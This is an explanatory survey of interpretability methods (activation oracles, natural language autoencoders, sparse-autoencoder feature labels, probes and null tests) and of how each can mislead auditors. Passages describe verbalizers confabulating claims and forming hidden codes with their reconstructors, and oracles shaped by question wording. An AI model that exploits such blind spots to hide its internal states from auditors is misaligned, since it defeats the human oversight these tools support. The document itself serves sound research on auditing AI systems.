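The verbalizer in the previous section accepted that New Zealand's currency was the shekel because the question said so. An investigator who suspects something is likely to ask leading questions without noticing. Jakkli and colleagues used oracles on Qwen models that avoid topics that are politically sensitive in China, and asked, for example, whether the model was hiding information about organ harvesting. A "yes" doesn't show that the oracle discovered this, because the question already contains the secret and the oracle is a copy of Qwen that learned about the topic from the same training data.

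They therefore ran the oracle without activations. It sometimes revealed more censored information this way than when it was given activations, perhaps because oracle training had weakened the restrictions on what it would say. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts.

Researchers can also ask an oracle about missing information when nothing is missing. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen pairs of maths problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary measurement. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that Qwen had written while working on both versions. When they asked the oracle about missing information, it reported some in 59 percent of the cases where nothing was missing, so a "yes" about an incomplete problem is very weak evidence that it detected the gap.

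The oracle also gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. This result is harder to interpret because Qwen may not have detected that anything was missing, which would have left little for the oracle to find.

By contrast, Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was telling a user what they wanted to hear, one oracle was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance. But when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUROC was 0.83, so most of what it could detect was missing from its printed answers.

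### Different wordings, same activations

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) measured how much the wording of a question matters. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a user wanted to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether the user should walk or drive. Qwen nearly always recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo took activations from 16 of these replies, at the words where Qwen gave its recommendation, and asked an oracle about them in three ways.

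| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

This test should have been easy because the activations came from the recommendation itself. Someone who tried only the first question might have concluded that the activations contained no answer. Jo therefore recommends checking every wording on a case with a known answer before interpreting a failure.

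The third question gave the best results, but it gives the oracle two answers to choose from. To find out which answer the oracle would give more often without relevant information, Jo asked it the same question about activations from unrelated texts on subjects such as philosophy and recipes. It answered "drive" 19 times out of 23. For this oracle and this question, "walk" is therefore much stronger evidence about the target model than "drive", which is weak evidence.

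Jo then used activations from just before Qwen stated its recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, including five of the six in which Qwen later recommended driving. Jo suggests that Qwen leaned towards walking at first and sometimes switched later. The nearby text may also have influenced the oracle, which answered "walk" 12 times out of 13 where that text mentioned only walking. Jo found the same tendency where the text mentioned both options, but the evidence is weak because only six replies recommended driving.

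The wording of an open question can also supply a wrong answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles to name a secret word that a target model had learned. The questions included "What is the secret word in this text?", and many of the wrong answers were "secret". When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that each oracle gave to 20 candidate words, accuracy rose for all four, from 41 to 65 percent for one and from 22 to 59 percent for another. Without activations, neither method could have exceeded 5 percent accuracy, so the activations contributed information that the free-text answers often failed to show.

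Asking the oracles how confident they were did not help to identify the mistakes. One of them reported 100 percent confidence nearly every time.

When Karvonen and colleagues first tested activation oracles, they wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task, picked the better one on a separate set of prompts, and reported its score. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't pick a question this way, just as they can't pick among the 32 outputs of Patchscopes. They can, however, fix the wording in advance and check whether the answers change when the activations do. Bauer and colleagues include a version of this check in their benchmark, using the same words taken from different contexts.

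It also helps to ask a two-option question with the options in both orders. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, average an oracle's scores over the two orders, which cancels any preference for the first option. A preference for a particular word, such as "drive", would remain. To detect that, the question has to be asked with unrelated activations or none. The workshop version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends the run without activations as a standard check.

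## Verbalizers whose wording comes from their training

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids leading questions because its verbalizer gets the same prompt with every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes an NLA's statements stronger evidence than an activation oracle's answers, which the question may have suggested. But a verbalizer learns in training what kind of thing to write, much as facilitators learned from their trainers to expect disclosures of abuse.

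### How an NLA learns to write

In an NLA, the verbalizer describes an activation and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. Both models start as copies of the target model.

The researchers take an activation from a middle or late layer, scale it to a fixed length and insert it at a placeholder in the verbalizer's prompt, which asks for four or five short snippets describing the activation. The reconstructor, which contains only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, takes the description as input. A learned linear map then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

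An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on examples. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at random points and asked it for the four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words. Claude saw the passages but no activations. When a passage about Korean history broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the dynasty's name had to be completed and that the style was that of a formal historical chronicle. The verbalizer learned to produce such descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

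Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt for Claude "deliberately leads the witness" because it asks what a model must be thinking instead of asking for a summary. They accept that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, but did not study this carefully.

Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and each description earns a reward:

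reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* sets out a reward that, if both have length 1, is 0 for a perfect match, −2 for a vector at right angles and −4 for one pointing the opposite way. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that scored best. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions at the same time and gets better at rebuilding activations from them.

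Another term, the Kullback–Leibler penalty, lowers the reward when the verbalizer's wording drifts too far from what it learned from Claude's examples. This keeps the descriptions readable. In some early runs without the examples, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

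The symbol h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50, and the NLA's predictions give 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs started with an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial examples and ended between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high FVE shows that the activation influences the verbalizer's words, which rules out one failure that discredited facilitated communication. If the text didn't depend on the activation, the reconstructor could do no better than predict the average activation.

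But the formula doesn't require the words to be true. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" for every passage about dogs and "Wednesday" for every passage about cats. The reconstructor would soon learn which activations each day stood for, and both models would get high rewards. In practice, only the initial examples and the penalty push the verbalizer to use words with their ordinary meanings.

### Starting from false descriptions

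Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's examples. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, using a fifth of the usual number of documents, and changed only the examples.

In one version, researchers ended every training example with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", in imitation of the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. The sentence never changed, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it used up part of a 150-token limit.

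Zhang and Turner then had Claude add a love of Carthage to the examples, such as by comparing a list of retailers to the city's merchant networks. These references also faded quickly. After 200 iterations, 0.6 percent of descriptions mentioned Carthage. At the end, 2 of 1,000 did, neither with affection, and one was about Carthage College.

In the most informative version, they told Claude to make every statement false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The table compares the resulting NLA with a control trained on ordinary examples. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 new passages, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage.

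| | Ordinary examples | False examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's examples | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although 99.3 percent of the second one's claims were implausible. A reader who knew only the FVE could not have told which to trust. The control also became less truthful as its reconstruction improved.

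The first of Zhang and Turner's two explanations is that a few true statements may provide most of the information about the activation. Claude usually quoted the end of a passage correctly even when told to invent everything, and the last word reveals a lot about an activation taken at that point. When they trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each example, which describes the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

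The other possibility is that the false statements vary regularly with the passage. Claude may invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about legal notices, so the reconstructor could learn to infer the topic from the falsehood. Both explanations could be right. In a quick follow-up, an NLA trained to quote the last 64 tokens of a passage also reached 0.67. It wrote loose imitations of the passages instead of analysing them, so even the genre of a description can come from the training examples.

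The Carthage results are less reassuring than they look, because training removed only what was useless for reconstruction. A bias that varied with the passage might help with reconstruction. For example, if Claude had called the model "suspicious" whenever a user wrote formally, the word would have helped the reconstructor recognise formal writing, and training could have preserved it whether or not the model was suspicious.

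Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and larger NLAs seem to be more accurate. According to Zhang and Turner, the text supported 64 percent of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, 28 percent about named entities and 24 percent about details. That NLA's FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either NLA in the table.

### Useful descriptions full of false claims

A description can be mostly false and still help someone answer questions about the passage. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy and usefulness separately by giving NLA descriptions to a language model in different roles. As the utility judge, the model was given only the description and answered questions about the passage, such as what its topic or tense was, or which of ten continuations was the real one. As the support judge,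 it compared each claim in the description with the passage. The model also counted defects in the description's writing.

These are the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released:

| Target model | Correct classification of the passage | Correct choice of continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
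| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

One passage explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader would correctly conclude from them that the passage reveals somebody's real name.

Lek and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions conveyed more than the topic. They paired similar passages with different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. The utility judge answered the question after seeing the description of the right passage, the description of the other passage, or no description.

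With no description, the judge was at chance, 50 percent. Late in training, the right description raised the typical probability of the correct answer to between 68 and 82 percent, depending on the model, and the other passage's description lowered it to between 8 and 20 percent (converted from average log scores). This resembles a mismatched trial, because only the activation changed while the verbalizer stayed the same, and the judge's answers changed with the activation. So the activations contribute some specific facts as well as themes, despite the invented names.

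When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three models, false claims and writing defects increased as FVE rose, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other, and they leave open whether better reconstruction necessarily increases confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, rather than the decline one would hope for.

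"Unsupported" here means unsupported by the passage. The support judge skipped predictions about what comes next and claims about the model's hidden computation, so the figures don't measure errors in describing the model's state. If the target model had misread the passage, an accurate report of its state could count as a false claim, but a misreading can hardly explain three different wrong names for one man.

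### Information that reconstruction cannot reward

Lek and colleagues use a small example to show that the reward can fail to credit even true and informative statements. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and four activations are equally likely: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). If the actual activation is "right", the description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four possibilities, so it should earn some reward.

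The reconstructor has to output a single vector of length 1. If it outputs "right" with no description, the squared error is 0 when the activation is right, 4 when it is left, and 2 when it is up or down, for an average of 2. By symmetry, every other output also averages 2. If the description is "horizontal", outputting "right" gives an error of 0 or 4 with equal probability, which again averages 2. Outputting "up" gives an error of 2 either way, so the description doesn't lower the average error even though it halves the possibilities.

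In general, the lowest achievable error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations consistent with the description. Right and left cancel out, so their average is zero, the same as the average of all four. A description gets a higher reward only if it makes this average longer.

In Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has to remove the noise. In their example, the noise has moved the activation from (1, 0) to about (0.55, 0.5), nearly as close to "up" as to "right". At the noise level they chose, a reconstructor without a description should give "right" a probability of 51 percent and "up" 44 percent. Its best estimate lies between them, with a squared error of 0.44. Adding the true description "horizontal" raises the probability of "right" to 96 percent and reduces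 the error to less than 0.01, so the description now earns a reward.

The example proves that the usual reward has a blind spot but doesn't show how large it is. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and few useful facts will leave the average exactly unchanged.

### Hidden codes and reliable claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated many of these worries and tested some of them. To check whether the verbalizer was encoding information in its exact wording, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, then gave them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes should have destroyed any information carried by odd word choices or paragraph order.

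Two other changes did reduce FVE substantially: condensing the description to two or three sentences, and removing contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both remove information, so the losses don't prove there is a code. But the loss from the coherence rewrite suggests that some contradictory claims helped the reconstructor.

The paraphrase test can't detect a code made of false content. For example, a verbalizer might write "Kristopher Ellis" whenever a passage reveals a singer's real name. Translating the text into French won't change the name, so if the reconstructor has learned what the name signals, it can still decode it.

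In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for codes of this kind in a small artificial setting. The texts came from templates with blanks for facts, so the true content of every activation was known. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured whether reconstruction got worse. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. For the facts affected by codes, the share of claims that mattered to reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims still helped, but the false words had evidently acquired a meaning that only the original verbalizer and reconstructor shared.

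The same claim-by-claim test gave a different result on Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Reconstruction was good, but it depended detectably on only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. Masking all the content words ruined the reconstruction, but paraphrasing did not. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist. The 2 percent is a minimum, because the test is insensitive and, in a control, detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time.

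Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Individual results were so noisy that the reconstructor is a poor way to check whether a particular claim is true.

They advise trusting themes more than details, and trusting claims that recur. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's description had the right subject but included a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. When they compared descriptions from the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true.

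Repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. The same verbalizer writes all ten descriptions, and neighbouring activations share most of their context, so a claim could also recur because of the verbalizer's habits. Two facilitators who had read the same file could agree for a similar reason. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the rule against the passages and found that it helped, whereas facilitators never checked their own rules of thumb. It is less certain that the rule works for claims about what the model is thinking, because no passage can confirm them.

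### Identifying an activation and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish words that identify an activation from words that characterise what it does. They argue that claims about a model's thinking are exactly the ones reconstruction can't check.

They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. If so, someone could delete the part about softening bad news, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little effect on the score. Any change in the score would depend on how the new wording moved the rebuilt vector, not on whether it was true.

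Researchers can tell these descriptions apart with an intervention, in which they change the activation and watch what the model does. Reconstruction does not test how such a change affects behaviour. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have changed it.

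On this view, the deletion experiment offers little reassurance, because the deleted claims were all about the passage, not the model's thinking. False claims about related subjects also helped more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld infer from this that claims help the reconstructor by being close to the right subject, and that true claims help only because they tend to be the closest.

Supporters of NLAs could reply that editing a description can change what the model does, as when "rabbit" became "mouse" in the couplet. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a word picks out a state with some influence on behaviour. But they argue that this evidence comes from the intervention, since a misleading word that picked out the same state would have earned the same reconstruction score.

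Šekrst and Geld's argument concerns what the score can establish, and doesn't show that characterisations are usually wrong. A verbalizer that began as a copy of the target model might describe that model's states well for other reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also don't treat reconstruction as proof, and recommend using descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld answer that such checks are least available where people most want to use NLAs, such as for finding a hidden goal that nobody planted.

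They propose that NLA reports put identifying and characterising claims in separate fields, and state how often the checkable claims are false. A researcher could then edit one characterising claim and run the original and edited reports through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, the researcher can add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the target model's state and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. This would take less effort than most interventions, but someone still has to work out what the claim predicts.

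### Changing the reward or the target model

Flow-NLA, the denoising method, reduced unsupported or contradicted claims without revealing the passage during reinforcement learning. Compared with ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same models, the share of such claims fell from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma and from 81 to 73 percent for Apertus, an openly developed model. Accuracy on the classification questions stayed within about one point. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new reward, like the old one, doesn't require claims to be true.

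Dingeto's remedy, decodability supervision, changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. During the target's training, small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from its activations, and the training adjusts the target so that these predictions are accurate. In the artificial setting, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared.

The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. With supervision, 44 percent of the words that the verbalizer attributed to the passage were actually in it, compared with 6 percent without supervision. A separately trained probe was a much better guide to the activation than the verbalizer's prose. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the unsupervised model.

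This gives auditors something to check a description against, but only for facts chosen in advance. On words that weren't chosen, the probe did no better than without supervision. Developers also have to build the method into the target's training, so it can't help with an existing model that nobody is allowed to retrain. Altering the chosen content in the activation hardly changed Pythia's behaviour, so a correct description may cover information that the model stores but doesn't use.

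The most direct remedy is to reward true descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the passage and four sampled continuations, then scored each description from 1 to 9. It gave the highest scores for specific, correct claims and penalized false ones heavily.

When Bazzani and Mossing applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. One passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one described only an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting". They got better results by training normally for 500 iterations and then adding the judge for 50 more, which made the claims substantially more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

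Stopping training earlier may also help with some tasks. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 iterations. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or which method Qwen had used to solve a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer dropped this information to make room for details that helped reconstruction more.

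Those details can come straight from the passage. One of their NLAs received activations from 12 consecutive positions, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of each passage instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Much of a good reconstruction score can therefore come from repeating words that the researcher already has.

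### Whether a truth reward makes the text the source

Unlike a facilitator who can see the picture, the verbalizer never sees the passage, so rewarding it for agreement with the passage does not make the passage the author of its descriptions. If a description correctly names an obscure town, the name must have come through the activation or from a lucky guess.

The reward can still change which parts of the activation the verbalizer reports, for example when the passage and the model's state disagree. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audits, an early version of Opus 4.6 seemed to identify a user writing in English as a Russian speaker. "The user is Russian" would be a false or unsupported statement about the passage, but it could be the most important fact about the activation. A verbalizer trained to agree with the passage would learn to leave it out.

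Bazzani and Mossing's scoring rules reduce this danger. The judge ignores claims about the model's inner state, and because descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, each such claim takes up space that a checkable fact could use. Lek and colleagues had a related concern. They avoided supervision from the passage because they expected it to bias descriptions away from what could be extracted from the activation alone.

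Bazzani and Mossing added the internal representation of an unrelated concept to Qwen's activations while it read a document, then checked whether the NLA mentioned the concept. As in a mismatched trial, the altered activation contained something the document did not. After the 50 iterations with the judge, the NLA mentioned the added concept less often. We would expect this if training with the judge had made the verbalizer favour the document over the activation when they conflict, although Bazzani and Mossing did not test that explanation.

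## Labels supplied by the analyst and patterns found in any network

A sparse autoencoder outputs a list of numbered features with a strength for each, and a person or another model has to name them. The name can therefore come from the analyst even if the feature's activity comes entirely from the target model. Analysts also make choices when they use probes and verbalizers, such as which layer to read and which outputs to publish. An analyst who makes those choices after seeing the results can find patterns almost anywhere, including in an untrained network.

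### How a feature gets its label

Šekrst and Geld point out that a sparse autoencoder's training does not reward a feature for having a meaning. Features are therefore labelled afterwards, from the passages in which they are most active. OpenAI researchers automated this for neurons, the individual units in a model's layers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they reported GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 and acknowledged that people wrote better ones. Others have since applied the procedure to features.

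The labelling model receives text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). In the OpenAI paper, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

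*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label. A separate copy then uses the label to sort 100 passages into active and inactive. The feature is active in 50 of them, and the other 50 are chosen at random. The score is the share sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

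Labelling models tend to describe more meaning than the passages contain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes a feature that was active on the word "tasks". Two of the three example passages are about earning cryptocurrency by completing tasks, and the third is about mitochondria. The labelling model wrote that the feature covers tasks and responsibilities, "often in a professional or organizational context". The network had random weights in all its layers, so it had never learned anything about professions.

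Another feature from the same network was active on the letters "lat", as in "latimes" and "Dovlatov", but its label begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". If a grader sees only passages in which the feature is active, this label will seem to fit all of them. If the grader also sees an equal number of inactive passages, the label fits those too, and its score falls to chance.

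### What a good score rewards

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of OpenAI's best labels, all scoring at least 0.8. For each label, they collected sentences containing things it covered and searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron responded to 64 percent of what its label covered, and the label covered 50 percent of what the neuron responded to. A neuron labelled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

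They use an invented case to show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label correctly predicts activity in the five passages that activate the neuron most strongly, which all contain "2000". The error can show up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent.

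A label can also describe something that only tends to occur alongside whatever activates the feature. Suppose that 40 of the 50 active passages for the "tasks" feature and 2 of the 50 random ones are about work. The label "duties at work" would then classify 88 of the 100 correctly, although the feature responds only to the word "tasks". If the tester replaced the random passages with 50 about work that don't contain that word, the same label would classify only 40 correctly. OpenAI's team improved its labels in a similar way, by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples and then revise the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

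According to Šekrst and Geld, Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score can't distinguish a true label from one that names only a correlate, and that the latter may fail on different text. Even a label that correctly describes when a neuron is active doesn't show what the model uses the neuron for. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced one neuron's value with the value it takes for a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. They suggest this may be partly because single neurons are the wrong unit to study.

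### Searching many layers and positions

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to track the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of small volumes separately, so some passed by chance, and the effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests. *Go Figure* (2025), a paper about images in neuroscience, argues that people often wrongly cite the salmon study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable, when the study's point was that analysts should make this correction.

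*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with BERT, an older Google language model. The researchers randomized all its weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and checked many directions at each layer for a correlation with the reviewer's opinion. Several directions passed the usual threshold for significance.

An analyst reading a 32-layer model at ten positions has 320 places to look. If none of them contains a real pattern and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 16 will look significant. A report that shows only the best layer and position will be convincing, and readers will have no way to know about the other 319. The same problem arises when someone looks through hundreds of features and publishes the four most striking.

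One solution is to choose the layer and position on one set of passages and test them on another. If the analyst wants to use all the data for both, a null test can include the search. The analyst runs the complete method many times on cases with nothing to find, picks the best of the 320 places each time, and compares those best scores with the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula for such comparisons:

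p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as well) / (1 + number of null runs)

With 20 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. An analyst who instead tested all 320 places separately and divided the threshold by 320 would need at least 6,399 null runs before any result could be significant.

### Earlier null tests for image explanations and probes

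*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) brought null tests to wide attention in interpretability. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a classifier on images with shuffled labels, so it had to memorize the answers and could only guess on new images.

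Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using the classifier. Plain gradients, which measure how much the classifier's output changes with each pixel, passed both tests. For some other methods, a bird was still recognizable in the map after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, so anyone judging by eye would have thought that the map still explained the classifier. But the correlation between the old and new maps had dropped to zero once the researchers took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer.

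In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of images could explain the failures. If a picture contains one handwritten digit on an empty background, a good map for a trained network will highlight the digit, but the map for a random network may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld trained a classifier on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one picture determined the answer. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one.

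*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite problem, that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score because its maps never resemble each other. A facilitator who typed random letters would pass a test that only checked whether her own picture affected the message. Besides changing when its source changes, a readout has to describe the source correctly. The paper also showed that randomizing one layer of a common type of network can leave the network's outputs largely unchanged, in which case a faithful explanation ought to stay similar too.

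A probe may learn its task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then made a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so every occurrence of "dog" might get tag 17. These tags follow no rule of language, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

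| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any tagging, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

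Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained probes to recognize a label's concept from groups of neurons. A probe scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the 16 neurons whose labels best matched the concept, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons.

Critics objected to details of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same random tag. The control therefore rewards pure memorization and is a different kind of task from the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

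Researchers still use control tasks. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a standard check, and newer controls are better matched to the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into a direct answer will help the model. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main results beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

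### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual label scores can tell a trained network from a random one. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
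- the same, but with the original token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token, so that the same word looked different each time

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, it read passages with certain words marked and judged whether those were the words that activated the feature. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version given noise in place of tokens scored around chance, which shows that the method does not give high scores to every set of features.

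The autoencoders could find features in the random networks because each word still produced its own recognizable pattern. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Features in the random versions mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A label such as "the word *papers*" is true of such a feature and easy to score, but it provides no information about what the model learned.

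Heap and colleagues therefore blame the metric. An earlier version of their paper was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the current title is about the metrics. They say that autoencoders may capture much more from a trained model than from a random one, and they mention two studies that found this difference, one on single-layer models and one on chess-playing models.

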